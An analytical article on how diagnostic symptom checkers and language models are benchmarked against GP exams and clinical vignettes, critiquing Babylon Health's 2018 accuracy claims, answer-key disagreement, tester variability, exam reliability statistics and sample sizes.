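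No case appeared in both tests, so they don't show how much of the drop of 11.7 percentage points came from having to ask questions. The CSA cases came from different authors and may have been harder to diagnose. The tester also volunteered nothing that the software did not ask about, which may have lowered the CSA score.

Chance could also explain the whole difference. The software missed 11 of the 51 cases. If those misses were spread at random across the two sets, two or fewer would be AKT cases about 30% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 percentage points in favour of the CSA cases to 30 in favour of the AKT cases.

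Babylon could have made a proper comparison, because during development it ran every in-house vignette twice, once with all the listed symptoms and risk factors and once with only those the chatbot elicited. The difference in scores between the two runs would show how much accuracy was lost when the chatbot had to gather the information itself. Razzaki and colleagues say the procedure helped them evaluate the software's history-taking, but they report no scores from it.

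### Where 81% and 72% came from

The figure of 81% is not in the paper. The unweighted mean of the two exam results is 80.8%, which rounds to 81%, while pooling the cases gives 40 out of 51, or 78.4%. Babylon may therefore have averaged the two percentages, which would give each AKT case 2.4 times the weight of a CSA case. This inference rests only on the matching arithmetic. Babylon Health's press release in Japanese and English, *バビロンのAI、世界の医療で初めて医師と匹敵する精度を達成* (2018), does not explain how the company calculated the score.

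The origin of 72% is harder to trace, because accounts differ on what it measures:

- Razzaki and colleagues call it the average pass mark over five years for the entire MRCGP exam.
- The English press release also calls it an average pass mark, but a footnote says that it comes from CSA results for 2012 to 2017.
- The Japanese text of the same release calls it the average pass rate, which would be the share of candidates who passed.
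- Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs* reports it as the average mark of real doctors, from data for 2013 to 2018.

A pass mark of 72% looks too high for the CSA. The exam had 117 marks, and Bradford VTS tells trainees that they generally need 72 to 78 of them, or 62% to 67%. The figure does not clearly come from the AKT either. Health Education England's *AKT feedback April 2014* (2014) gives a pass mark of 67% for that sitting, with a mean score of 72.2% and a pass rate of 72.5%. Babylon may have mistaken a mean score or pass rate for a pass mark, but figures from one sitting are not enough to confirm this.

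Even a correct pass mark would have been the wrong comparison for the CSA cases. CSA examiners graded management and communication as well as data gathering, so listing the right condition in 75% of cases is not equivalent to scoring 75% on the exam. The AKT is a closer comparison because each correct answer earns one mark, but its clinical questions include treatment, and a candidate asked for the most likely diagnosis must choose one. The Star's *What's up doc?* (2018) reported that the software "correctly answered 81%" of the questions, but few readers would have guessed that an answer could count as correct when the right condition was third on the software's list.

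Within days, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney, pointed out in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018) that Babylon had given no top-1 results for the exam cases. Another part of Babylon's paper allows a rough estimate. There, the software put the right diagnosis in its top three in 29 cases and put it first in 21 of them. If the same proportion held for the exam cases, it would have named the right condition first in about 29 of the 51, or 57%. The real figure could be quite different, because the cases were not the same. The software also had a harder task than an AKT candidate in one respect, since it ranked the conditions in its model while a candidate often chooses from a short list.

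Sampling error alone would undermine the claim that the software beat the 72% benchmark, because pooling all 51 cases gives an interval of 65% to 88% for its score.

### The College's objections and Babylon's reply

The RCGP criticised the claim before Babylon put the paper online. Its vice chair, Martin Marshall, told Pulse that it was "dubious" to say the algorithm had done better than the average MRCGP candidate. The College's main technical objection was that Babylon had used revision questions, which do not necessarily match the range or standard of the real exam. That is correct, but Babylon had little choice because the RCGP does not publish past papers. The company said it had mapped its questions to the current curriculum to make them as realistic as possible. Mapping would help match the range of topics but would not show whether the questions were as difficult as those in the exam.

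Marshall also argued that computers and GPs cannot be compared, and that no app could do what a GP does. Neither point affects whether the software diagnosed the cases correctly. More relevantly, he said that an app might pass an automated knowledge test and still be unable to handle the uncertainty and risk of a real case.

Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, told the trade publication MobiHealthNews that the College was "completely off the mark". He said the company had never claimed an app could do everything a GP does, and that it had presented the questions "in exactly the same format as the MRCGP exam". The claim about the format was wrong, because a CSA candidate questions an actor, whereas in Babylon's test a tester gave the software facts from a book.

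The paper was more careful than the publicity. Razzaki and colleagues say that they used a limited set of questions, that the MRCGP assesses many skills they did not test, and that the results do not show that the system could pass the full exam. But Babylon's founder and chief executive, Ali Parsa, spoke of a machine able to pass "with flying colours in its first go" (Digital Health News, *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’*, 2018).

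Critics also objected to the way Babylon launched the results. The company presented them at the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, and named the college as a collaborator. The college said in a statement that it had supplied clinical scenarios but that "this was not a joint project", and it called for studies in real patients. Finnikin, a GP and researcher at the University of Birmingham, complained in *Babylon’s ‘chatbot’ claims were no more than clever PR* that the company had formatted an unreviewed document to look like a journal article and that newspapers had treated it as one. Babylon replied that sharing early findings was standard academic practice and promised a peer-reviewed study later that year.

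### Seven doctors and a hundred vignettes

The simulated consultations are better evidence than the exam cases, because the software and the doctors faced the same kind of task. Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes, each describing a patient aged at least 16 with a condition in Babylon's model. GPs played the patients and consulted the doctors on duty and the software separately, disclosing details in stages as in the allergic rhinitis vignette. The doctors being tested were locums, temporary GPs whom Babylon hired for the study. A senior doctor who had not taken part in the consultations then decided which levels of urgency were acceptable for each case.

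| | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Range for individual doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (reference diagnosis anywhere on the list) | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1–93.8% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9–56.5% |
| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2–100% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7–94.1% |

The doctors' average recall depends heavily on Doctor B, who included the right diagnosis in 64.1% of cases, while the other doctors all did so in at least 80%. Coiera noted that without Doctor B, the other six beat the software on every diagnostic measure. Their average recall is 87.3%, and their average precision is 44.7%, only 0.3 points above the software's. The comparison is fragile because leaving out one participant can overturn it, although performing badly is not a good reason to exclude a doctor, since some GPs do perform badly.

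The software worked through all 100 cases, while Doctor B saw 78 and the other doctors saw between 47 and 70. Coiera suggested that the software might by chance have received more of the easy cases, and recommended giving every participant the same cases in random order. He also criticised the lack of statistical tests. Baker and colleagues later added a 95% interval of 75.6% to 92.3% for the doctors' average recall. The Wilson interval for the software is 71% to 87%. The two intervals overlap so much that the study cannot show which was better, or rule out a difference large enough to matter to patients.

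A triage recommendation counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the judge's minimum, and as appropriate if it was also no more urgent than the judge's maximum. The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of patients who were given advice that was too urgent. Babylon's advice was too urgent for 7% of patients and not urgent enough for 3%, while the doctors' averages were 2.6% and 6.9%. The software was more cautious than the doctors, but its advice fell outside the acceptable range about as often.

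Three of Babylon's own GPs repeated the triage assessment, and all three also found the software safer than the average doctor, by 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points. But they disagreed about its caution. One considered its advice appropriate in 74.0% of cases, compared with 83.5% for the doctors, while another put the software ahead, by 75.0% to 71.5%.

#### Who rated the lists of diagnoses

The senior doctor and two of Babylon's GPs rated each whole list poor, okay, good or excellent, because a list can include the right condition and still be a poor guide to what might be wrong. They did not know whether a doctor or the software had produced each list.

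| Share of lists rated okay or better | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Range for individual doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor | 83.0% | 90.4% | 78.2–97.9% |
| First Babylon GP | 52.0% | 84.0% | 76.9–93.8% |
| Second Babylon GP | 53.0% | 71.1% | 51.3–82.4% |

Razzaki and colleagues describe the software's lists as comparable in quality to the doctors' according to two of the three raters, because its score from each fell within the doctors' range. Both of those raters scored it above only one doctor, Doctor B. All three raters scored it below the doctors' average, and the first Babylon GP rated 48% of its lists poor. These ratings are less favourable to Babylon than the recall and precision scores, and they were not in the press release.

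The researchers suspected that some raters disliked long lists. They changed the software's display thresholds to produce shorter lists, with higher precision and lower recall, and the two Babylon GPs then rated it much more highly. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose the new setting after seeing the first ratings, so a fresh set of cases would have been a better test. The acknowledgements also list the senior doctor among those who helped to write the vignettes, so he was not entirely independent of the test material.

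Coiera objected that only one rater was independent of Babylon and that the company had not measured how well the raters agreed. Babylon's paper acknowledges that the raters disagreed considerably, and concludes that there is probably no adequate gold standard for a list of diagnoses.

#### Conditions that favoured one side

Doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the list of conditions in Babylon's model. Otherwise, raters could have recognised a doctor's answers by an unfamiliar condition or different wording. The rule probably helped the doctors' recall, because the right answer was always among the options, but it may have lowered their ratings by keeping them from giving a fuller or more precise set of possibilities. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledge both effects.

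Restricting the cases to conditions in the model helped the software. In ordinary use, some patients using Babylon's chatbot would have conditions outside the model, which it could not have diagnosed. A GP could at least have recognised some of these conditions. Coiera compared the restriction to letting the software skip questions it could not answer, but not letting doctors do the same.

He went further and called the study a test on cases for which the software "has already been trained". Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, denied this to MobiHealthNews, saying, as the paper does, that nobody had used the test vignettes to train or adjust the model. There is no evidence against Johri's account for the 100 vignettes, and a condition can be in the model without the case being in the training data. The exam cases are less clear, because a footnote in Babylon Health's release says that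 the company used example questions during "exam preparation and testing", though it could have used different questions for each purpose.

Some of the GPs who played patients worked for Babylon. Coiera worried that they might know how best to present information to the software, and that whoever typed in their answers might add clinical judgement when translating them into terms it recognised. Johri replied that none of these GPs had helped to develop or test the system. That makes deliberate or informed coaching less likely, but any clinically trained person typing in the answers could still add judgement when translating them.

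#### The 98% figure

Babylon also announced that its software was 98% accurate on the conditions GPs see most often, while the doctors scored between 52% and 99%. These figures came from recalculating the role-play results, not from another test. Razzaki and colleagues weighted each vignette by how many people develop the condition each year, so that common illnesses counted for far more than rare ones. The weighting raised the software's recall from 80.0% to 97.9% and the doctors' average from 83.9% to 85.3%.

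Weighting by frequency is sensible in principle, since GPs spend most of their time on common problems, but with only 100 cases, a handful dominate the result. Weighting cut Doctor A's recall from 80.9% to 52.0%, largely because the doctor missed the diagnosis in one vignette about a very common condition. The 52.0% figure became the bottom of the range in the press release. The paper warns that the weighted results are highly sensitive to a few vignettes.

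### The Semigran vignettes

Razzaki and colleagues also tested the software on vignettes that Hannah Semigran and colleagues had used in 2015 to audit 23 symptom checkers. Semigran's team had found large differences in accuracy. The following year they compared symptom checkers with doctors, and the doctors did much better.

Babylon's team argued that the 2016 comparison was unfair because it did not properly assess how doctors and symptom checkers gather information. This objection has some merit, because part of a doctor's lead may come from the format if the doctor reads a complete case while the symptom checker has to ask for the details. The same objection applies to Babylon's AKT test, which supplied all the case details at the start.

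The team repeated its role-play method with 30 of the Semigran vignettes and three doctors. It left out cases involving children or skin conditions. It also left out a tetanus case, because the disease is so rare in the UK that the model did not include it. The 2015 audit also excluded conditions beyond a program's scope.

The software named the right condition first in 21 of the 30 cases (70.0%), compared with an average of 75.3% for the doctors. It had the right condition in its top three in 29 cases (96.7%), compared with 90.3% for the doctors. Which did better therefore depends on the scoring rule, and 30 cases are too few to be confident in either lead. The 95% interval for the software's top-1 accuracy is 52% to 83%. These are the only results in the paper that compare software and doctors on published cases by both measures. Top-3 scoring can be generous, since it gave the software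 credit in eight cases where it ranked at least one wrong diagnosis above the right one.

### The Lancet letter and the published paper

In November 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong published a letter on the study in *The Lancet*, titled *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. They praised Babylon for releasing a fairly detailed description of its system, according to Management in Practice, but found no convincing evidence that it could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. They added that it "might perform significantly worse", and called for further clinical evaluation and guidelines for testing such software.

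Johri answered that Babylon had never set out to show that its system was better than doctors in natural settings, and had described the consultations as only "semi-naturalistic". That was true of the paper, but Babylon had told the public that its software was "on-par with practicing clinicians", and the study was too small to support even that. To show that two groups perform equally well, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then test enough cases to rule it out, and Babylon did neither. Johri said that a larger study in real-world conditions was under way.

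The peer-reviewed paper by Baker and colleagues appeared in November 2020, two years later than Babylon had promised. It reports the same role-play consultations from June 2018 and the same 30 Semigran vignettes, and says that studies in real clinics are still needed. It omits the AKT and CSA results and the comparison with 72%. Babylon collapsed in 2023, and the health company eMed bought its UK business.

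## How the answer key, the tester and the number of cases change the score

The doctors who rated Babylon's lists of diagnoses disagreed considerably, so a program might lose marks for a reasonable answer. A team at Imperial College London tested this on a larger set of cases. The RCGP had convened a roundtable of experienced GPs, who wrote 139 vignettes covering self-limiting illness, general practice and urgent care. They gave each one an answer key with three diagnoses in order of likelihood and one level of urgency. The Imperial team then gave the vignettes, without the key, to three GPs who had no connection with the software under test.

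The study has two versions. A 2021 preprint compared three symptom checkers, Healthily, Ada and Babylon, and reported a total of 2,774 simulated consultations. The journal version, *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking … online symptom checkers?* (El-Osta, Webber and colleagues, 2022), covers only Healthily and 834 simulations. Healthily, a London company, paid for the work. The researchers describe the funding as unconditional, say the company had no role in the design or analysis, and declare no competing interests.

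### When GPs disagree with the key

All three outside GPs gave the roundtable's first diagnosis as their first choice in 45 of the 139 vignettes (32.4%). Two did so in 36 vignettes (25.9%), only one did so in 20 vignettes (14.4%), and none did in the other 38 (27.3%).

The GPs saw the whole vignette, and their top-1 accuracy against the roundtable's key was 52%, 58% and 53%. Counting a match anywhere among their three diagnoses raises the scores to between 79% and 82%. A program with a top-1 accuracy of 55% on these cases would look poor on its own but ordinary beside the GPs, so a benchmark score needs to be compared with doctors' scores on the same cases, marked against the same key.

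Part of the disagreement comes from how people write vignettes. The roundtable started with a condition and wrote a story to fit it, whereas the GPs had only the story, which might fit several conditions. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) note in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* that vignettes usually describe a new complaint before any tests, when more than one answer may be right.

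El-Osta and colleagues are right that none of the GPs was necessarily wrong. If only one of three GPs misses the reference diagnosis, that GP may have made a mistake, but if all three miss it, the problem is more likely to be the vignette. El-Osta and colleagues go too far when they argue that GPs do not diagnose at all, because a diagnosis needs tests to confirm it, and that software therefore cannot diagnose either. GPs diagnose shingles or hay fever from the history and a look at the patient, and the RCGP grades its candidates on diagnosis.

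Urgency divided the GPs even more.

| | Self-care | Primary care | Urgent care | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCGP roundtable | 22 | 85 | 32 | 0 |
| First outside GP | 19 | 72 | 45 | 3 |
| Second outside GP | 15 | 86 | 38 | 0 |
| Third outside GP | 15 | 41 | 83 | 0 |
| Consolidated key | 18 | 87 | 34 | 0 |

The third GP sent 83 of the 139 patients to urgent care, more than twice as many as the second GP, even though both had the same instructions. Different instructions do explain some of the gap between the GPs and the roundtable, because the roundtable set the urgency by the most likely diagnosis and the GPs had to set it by the most severe one on their list.

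### How a new key reversed the ranking

The researchers combined the four sets of opinions into the consolidated key in the last row. For each vignette, they pooled up to twelve diagnoses, three from the roundtable and three from each GP, and ranked them by how often they appeared. They based the urgency on the most severe diagnosis on the new list. They scored the three symptom checkers against both keys.

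| Correct triage | Runs | Roundtable's key | Consolidated key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 139 | 61.2% | 42.4% |
| Babylon | 139 | 57.6% | 45.3% |
| Healthily | 556 | 43.3% | 61.9% |

The order reversed, and the sponsor's product went from last to first, although the programs' advice was the same in both columns.

The change of rule could produce such a reversal. Suppose a vignette lists three diagnoses, with the most likely first: indigestion, costochondritis (inflammation where the ribs join the breastbone) and heart attack. The roundtable's rule bases the right advice on indigestion, so it might be self-care, while the new rule bases it on the heart attack, so it is to call an ambulance. A program that triages on the most likely condition would therefore be right under the roundtable's rule but dangerously wrong under the new one, and the reverse holds for a program that triages on the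 worst plausible condition. According to the preprint, Ada and Babylon use the most likely condition and Healthily uses the worst plausible one. That doesn't fit Babylon's own account, which says its system weighed the harm from every possible disease.

The published numbers suggest that something besides the switch from the most likely to the most severe diagnosis affected the scores. If the diagnoses stay the same, that switch can only raise a vignette's urgency. The consolidated key has four fewer self-care cases and two more urgent ones than the roundtable's, which upward moves alone would produce only if between four and six vignettes changed category. But Ada lost 26 correct answers, so at least 26 vignettes must have changed, many of them downwards. Those downward moves must have come from the new lists of diagnoses, unless the researchers also changed how they coded the programs'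 advice.

For Healthily, a change of coding looks likely. In the tables that El-Osta and colleagues published, 127 of the 556 runs produced no triage advice when the researchers scored them against the roundtable's key, but only 14 of the same runs produced none against the consolidated key. Whether a program gave advice cannot depend on the key. Correct answers rose by 103 and wrong ones by 10, which together make up exactly the 113 runs that stopped counting as blank. Had those runs counted from the start, Healthily's score on the roundtable's key could have been anywhere from 43% to 64%, and it might never have been last. (*BMJ Open*, the journal, issued a correction to the paper in July 2022.)

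The overall figures for unsafe advice, meaning advice less urgent than the key required, were calculated incorrectly. The paper gives 28.6% for Healthily, which is the sum of 4.3% of the primary-care runs and 24.3% of the urgent ones. Those percentages have different totals, so they can't be added. The table shows 48 unsafe runs out of 556, or 8.6%. The preprint's figures of 43.3% for Ada and 47.5% for Babylon contain the same error and should be about 18% and 15%. Healthily still has the lowest rate after correction, but Babylon's is now lower than Ada's.

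The study is therefore good evidence that GPs disagree about vignettes, but only weak evidence of which checker triages best. Its diagnostic results were more consistent. Ada matched the roundtable's diagnoses most often (54.0% of vignettes, against 37.4% for Healthily and 28.1% for Babylon) and also led when scored against the consolidated key. Part of its lead came from answering more often, since it nearly always offered a diagnosis, while the other two offered none for about a quarter of the vignettes.

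El-Osta and colleagues suggest adding more doctors to a panel until their opinions settle. A larger panel would reduce the influence of one unusual GP, such as the third one here. It would not help with a vignette on which competent doctors split evenly, because a majority key would still mark half of them wrong. For those cases, benchmark designers could accept several answers or rewrite the vignette. They could also report a separate score for the cases on which everyone agreed, 45 of the 139 here. They need to choose their rule for urgency before they see any program's answers.

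### The person who types in the case

In the question-by-question format, a tester answers the program's questions on the patient's behalf. The Imperial testers were two laypeople and four research assistants without medical training. No vignette covers every question a program might ask, so where information was missing, the testers had instructions to assume that the patient did not smoke, was not pregnant or obese, took no medicines and had no important medical history.

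Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, measured how much the tester matters. They used 114 of the same vignettes and left out 25 that described people without symptoms or with illnesses already diagnosed, or that had no agreed answer. Three testers ran every vignette through Healthily under each of three sets of instructions:

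- Free testers chose for themselves which symptoms to enter as the presenting complaint.
- Partially free testers entered a complaint that three doctors had worded in advance.
- Restricted testers did the same and also declined any symptom the vignette did not mention, apart from synonyms and broader categories. If the vignette mentioned knee pain, they would accept "pain in leg" but refuse "pain on walking".

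Meczner and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Free | Partially free | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa for the most likely condition | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Kappa for triage | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Vignettes on which all three testers got the same condition | 36 (32%) | 62 (54%) | 73 (64%) |

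Most of the improvement came from standardising the presenting complaint. The three free testers entered complaints with the same medical meaning in only 21 of the 114 vignettes. When each tester repeated the exercise about six months later, the program's leading diagnosis matched the earlier one in only 47% to 51% of vignettes. Software updates could explain some of those changes, but the testers also typed different complaints the second time, with the same meaning as the first in only 33% to 57% of vignettes.

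Scores still varied between the restricted testers, despite their strict instructions. With the same cases and the same key, the program's top-1 accuracy was 43.9% for one tester, 50.9% for another and 57.0% for the third, a standard deviation of 5.35 percentage points. Drawing a different 114 cases of the same kind would typically move a score near 50% by 4.7 points. With only three testers the spread is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the choice of tester mattered about as much as the choice of cases.

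The gathering loss also varies with the tester. If a program got 70% of these cases right from the full text, its loss would be 26 points based on the first tester's runs and 13 based on the third's. The tester affects only the question-by-question score, because anyone can paste in the same full text. A researcher with a single tester therefore cannot tell how much of the loss is due to the program.

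#### Where the errors came from

Meczner and colleagues compared every restricted consultation with its vignette. All three testers had reproduced the vignette exactly in only 35 of the 114 cases, and in 15 cases none of them had. Some errors were slips, but others were unavoidable, such as when the program required testers to say whether a cough was dry or productive and the vignette mentioned only a cough. In one case, the vignette described a patient with multiple sexual partners but did not mention protection, and all three testers made a sensible guess and told the program that the sex was unprotected.

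The researchers then calculated an adjusted accuracy using only the consultations that matched their vignettes exactly. It was 55.6% when they dropped the 15 cases with no matching consultation, and 56.1% when they corrected and repeated those cases. The unadjusted average across the three testers was 50.6%. The adjustment isolates the quality of the program's medical data and reasoning, but it also removes mistakes that users will make at home, some of them because the program asks unclear questions. Buyers therefore also need the unadjusted figure to judge how the product will perform.

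They proposed separately measuring one such weakness, how well a program interprets the complaint a user enters. In a trial, one tester entered different wordings of 51 complaints into three checkers. A program scored two points for recognising the symptom, one for recognising only a broader category and none for being wrong. The programs scored between 53% and 68% of the available points.

Healthily also financed this study, and the investigators were its employees. The company has an interest in showing that modest scores are partly due to the testers. However, the testers were not employees and did not know the study's real purpose, the paper reports unflattering results, and the investigators declined to rank the three programs on comprehension because of their position. The software also changed between the three phases, from a June 2022 version to one from April 2023, so comparing accuracy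 between the groups is unreliable, although testers within each group used the same version.

#### Remedies

Meczner and colleagues recommend that researchers set the presenting complaint in advance for every vignette, with one symptom in some and several in others, and use several testers with written instructions. When the testers get different results, a reviewer who has not seen the answer key should check their consultations against the vignette. El-Osta and colleagues would prefer studies in which real patients, who know details such as whether their cough is dry, use the software and a panel of doctors assesses the same people.

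Testers' backgrounds also affect the score. In their systematic review, *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians had entered the information in most studies. Clinicians may describe symptoms differently from the patients who have them, so those scores may not apply to the public.

### The dispute over the SCA's reliability

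Exams for doctors also have to separate a candidate's ability from the luck of the cases and the examiner. Psychometricians who dispute the RCGP's reliability figures for the SCA argue that twelve consultations cannot supply 36 independent grades. They took their complaint to the GMC in November 2025. One of them, Richard Wakeford, had helped develop the SCA's two predecessors.

The College uses Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability:

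α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k parts / variance of the total score).

The answer depends on what counts as a part, as an invented example shows. Suppose each grade is the sum of three independent components. The candidate's general ability has a variance of 1. How well the case and its examiner happen to suit the candidate has a variance of 2.5, and all three grades for a consultation share it. Unshared noise has a variance of 8. The variance of the total score is then

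36² × 1 + 12 × 3² × 2.5 + 36 × 8 = 1,854.

- With 36 grades as the parts, each has a variance of 11.5 and they sum to 414. Alpha is 36/35 × (1 − 414/1,854) = 0.80.
- With 12 consultations as the parts, each has a variance of 55.5 and they sum to 666. Alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 666/1,854) = 0.70.

Both calculations use the same marks. The first gives a higher result because a good match between candidate and case raises three grades at once, and the calculation counts this as evidence of consistent ability.

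Reliability determines the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between a candidate's mark and the average mark that he or she would get over many sittings:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability).

If candidates' marks have a standard deviation (SD) of 12, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 5.4 marks at a reliability of 0.80 and 6.6 at 0.70. A candidate whose long-run average is five marks below the pass mark would have about an 18% chance of passing a given sitting at a reliability of 0.80, and 22% at 0.70.

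According to Pulse, the complainants say that the error lowers the pass mark by two or three marks and lets through more than 150 candidates a year who should have failed. Withnall counts 5,998 attempts at the SCA in 2024/25, of which 150 would be 2.5%. The SEM can affect the pass mark only if the College adds an allowance for it. If it adds one SEM and the SD is 12, a fall in reliability from 0.80 to 0.70 moves the pass mark by only 1.2 marks. A change of two or three marks would need a much larger overstatement of reliability, with the true figure between about 0.62 and 0.51, or a wider spread of marks.

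The College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, defends the method but acknowledged to Pulse that some other postgraduate clinical assessments use different ones. The RCGP says it calculates alpha at domain level because it designed the exam around three domains, and that a value above 0.7 typically indicates reliable performance. In an RCGP (2024) article, the chief examiner called the SCA's coefficients "the highest of this sort of examination". That comparison means little if other exams calculate theirs at consultation level.

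The critics have the stronger statistical argument. The College's own definition of reliability is whether candidates would get similar results if the exam were repeated under comparable conditions, and a repeat would have new cases and examiners. The two calculations would agree if there were no shared component, so the size of the difference has to be measured. The College could show it by publishing alpha calculated both ways.

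The GMC at first told Wakeford that its standards did not require a detailed explanation of how a college calculates reliability. After the formal complaint, it said that the letter raised "some very serious concerns" and that it was looking into them. The GMC appears to have published no ruling by December 2026. It may be reluctant to make one, because it had written in a letter about exam errors that deciding an exam's pass threshold was not its job (GMC, 2025). The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Quality assurance processes for exams* (2026) advises colleges to consider an independent reviewer for the analysis of results. This guidance followed particular concern about wrong results in a hospital medicine exam, and it does not discuss the SCA's reliability.

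Another limitation of alpha is that it depends on how widely the candidates vary as well as on the precision of the exam, as Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) point out in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*. An SEM of 5.4 gives a reliability of 0.80 when the candidates' scores have an SD of 12, but only 0.64 when the SD is 9. A software benchmark can likewise have a high alpha because the programs tested included both excellent and very poor ones, and still be unable to separate the best two.

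### Counting cases

The error that the psychometricians allege is easy to make with software. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 57.7% to 65.9% for Healthily's triage on the consolidated key, which treats its 556 runs as 556 separate cases. They were 139 cases that four people had each entered once. When m testers run each of n cases, the effective number of cases is roughly

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

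where ρ is the correlation between results on the same case. If ρ is 0.5, the 556 runs are worth about 222 independent cases and the interval widens to about 56% to 68%. Scoring diagnosis, triage and management on one vignette does not create three cases either.

*Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy in Suggesting Reproductive Health Conditions* describes the number of vignettes an evaluation needs as "not well defined" and reports that other studies have used between 3 and 400. A researcher can calculate the number after deciding how small a difference matters. Suppose one program's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 85%, and each gets its own set of cases. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power) and accepts a 5% risk of announcing one when none exists (the significance level). Each set then needs

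(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 cases,

or 1,800 altogether. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

Comparing two programs usually takes far fewer cases if both get the same ones. With separate sets, one program may get harder cases by chance, and the study has to be large enough to make that unlikely. If both programs get the same 750 of 1,000 shared cases right and the same 100 wrong, those 850 cases don't help to decide which program is better. Of the other 150, the better program alone is right on 100 and the weaker program alone on 50, so they score 85% and 80%. The number of shared cases needed to detect that 5-point difference is approximately 2.8² × D / 0.05², where D is the share of cases that only one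 program gets right.

| Only the better program right | Only the weaker program right | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 160 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 17% | 12% | about 910 |

In the last row, the two programs' errors are unrelated, so sharing vignettes no longer reduces the number each program must run, but the researcher still writes only 910 instead of 1,800. If programs disagree as often as in the third row, a shared set of 139 vignettes can reliably detect a gap of about nine points. Smaller gaps between symptom checkers on a set that size could easily be chance.

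Adding cases will not correct errors in the answer key or those of a tester who consistently misreads a certain kind of question. A researcher with a fixed budget may learn more from 300 vignettes checked by several doctors and entered by three testers than from 900 written by one author and entered by one tester.

A paired comparison also needs each program's result on every case, because the overall percentages do not show which cases the programs differed on. Wallace and colleagues found that only two of the studies they reviewed had published their vignettes. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, which compared six checkers and three doctors, is more useful here because it published online the vignettes, the doctors' answers and screenshots of the software sessions.

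## Language models on written AKT-style questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of the problems with vignettes, because it hardly matters who runs the test and marking needs no clinical judgement. Researchers began giving AKT-style questions to large language models within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By mid-2025 the models' scores had risen from below the pass mark to nearly 100%.

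### From a fail to 99%

In *Trialling a Large Language Model (ChatGPT) in General Practice*, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 674 questions in January and February 2023. Of these, 599 came from GP SelfTest, the RCGP's online practice tool, which Babylon had also used for its AKT cases. The other 75 came from two practice papers on other websites. The team left out 46 questions that contained images or tables.

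ChatGPT answered every question twice, in separate sessions, and averaged 60.2%. The AKT pass mark had averaged 70.4% over the previous two years, so ChatGPT would probably have failed. It gave the same answer both times on only 83% of the questions. Of its 537 responses marked wrong, only 10 expressed uncertainty or gave no answer. ChatGPT did not do noticeably worse in the subjects in which examiners most often told trainees to improve.

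Richard Armitage, a GP with an honorary post at the University of Nottingham, ran two smaller trials later that year. In *ChatGPT prepares for the AKT, and does rather well* (Armitage, 2023), he gave the newer GPT-4 the 45 text-only questions from a set of 53 that the RCGP publishes for practice. In *Three AIs sit the GP SelfTest* (Armitage, 2023), he compared GPT-4 with Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 on 15 text-only questions drawn at random from SelfTest. He graded the three A−, B+ and C+, but the highest and lowest scores differed by only two questions. The 95% intervals are 62–96% for GPT-4 and 48–89% for Claude 2.

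| Published | Model | Questions | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 674 | SelfTest and two practice papers | 60.2% |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 | 45 | RCGP practice questions | 96.7% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 15 | SelfTest | 86.7% |
| November 2023 | Bard | 15 | SelfTest | 80.0% |
| November 2023 | Claude 2 | 15 | SelfTest | 73.3% |
| June 2025 | o3 | 100 | SelfTest | 99.0% |
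| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | SelfTest | 95.0% each |

The last two rows come from *Performance of leading large language models in May 2025* (Armitage, 2025). On 25 May 2025, Armitage gave four models the same 100 randomly chosen SelfTest questions and told each to answer as a GP in the UK. All four were leading examples of what developers call reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. This time he kept the questions with clinical images and laboratory results. Each model had one attempt at each question, and SelfTest supplied the correct answers. Doctors who had answered the same questions scored 73.0% on average.

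Press accounts differ on who did this work. Pulse Today's *AI models outperform GPs in MRCGP-style exams* credits researchers at University College London, King's College London and Stanford. The paper has one author, Armitage, and Digital Health's *AI outperforms GPs in MRCGP exams, finds study* places him at Nottingham.

### Reading the 2025 result

o3's lead over the other three models could be due to chance. If another model correctly answered the one question o3 missed, then o3 was right on five of the six questions on which the two differed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. If both models missed that question, o3 was right on all four questions on which they differed, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time. The intervals also overlap, at 95–99.8% for o3 and 89–98% for each of the others.

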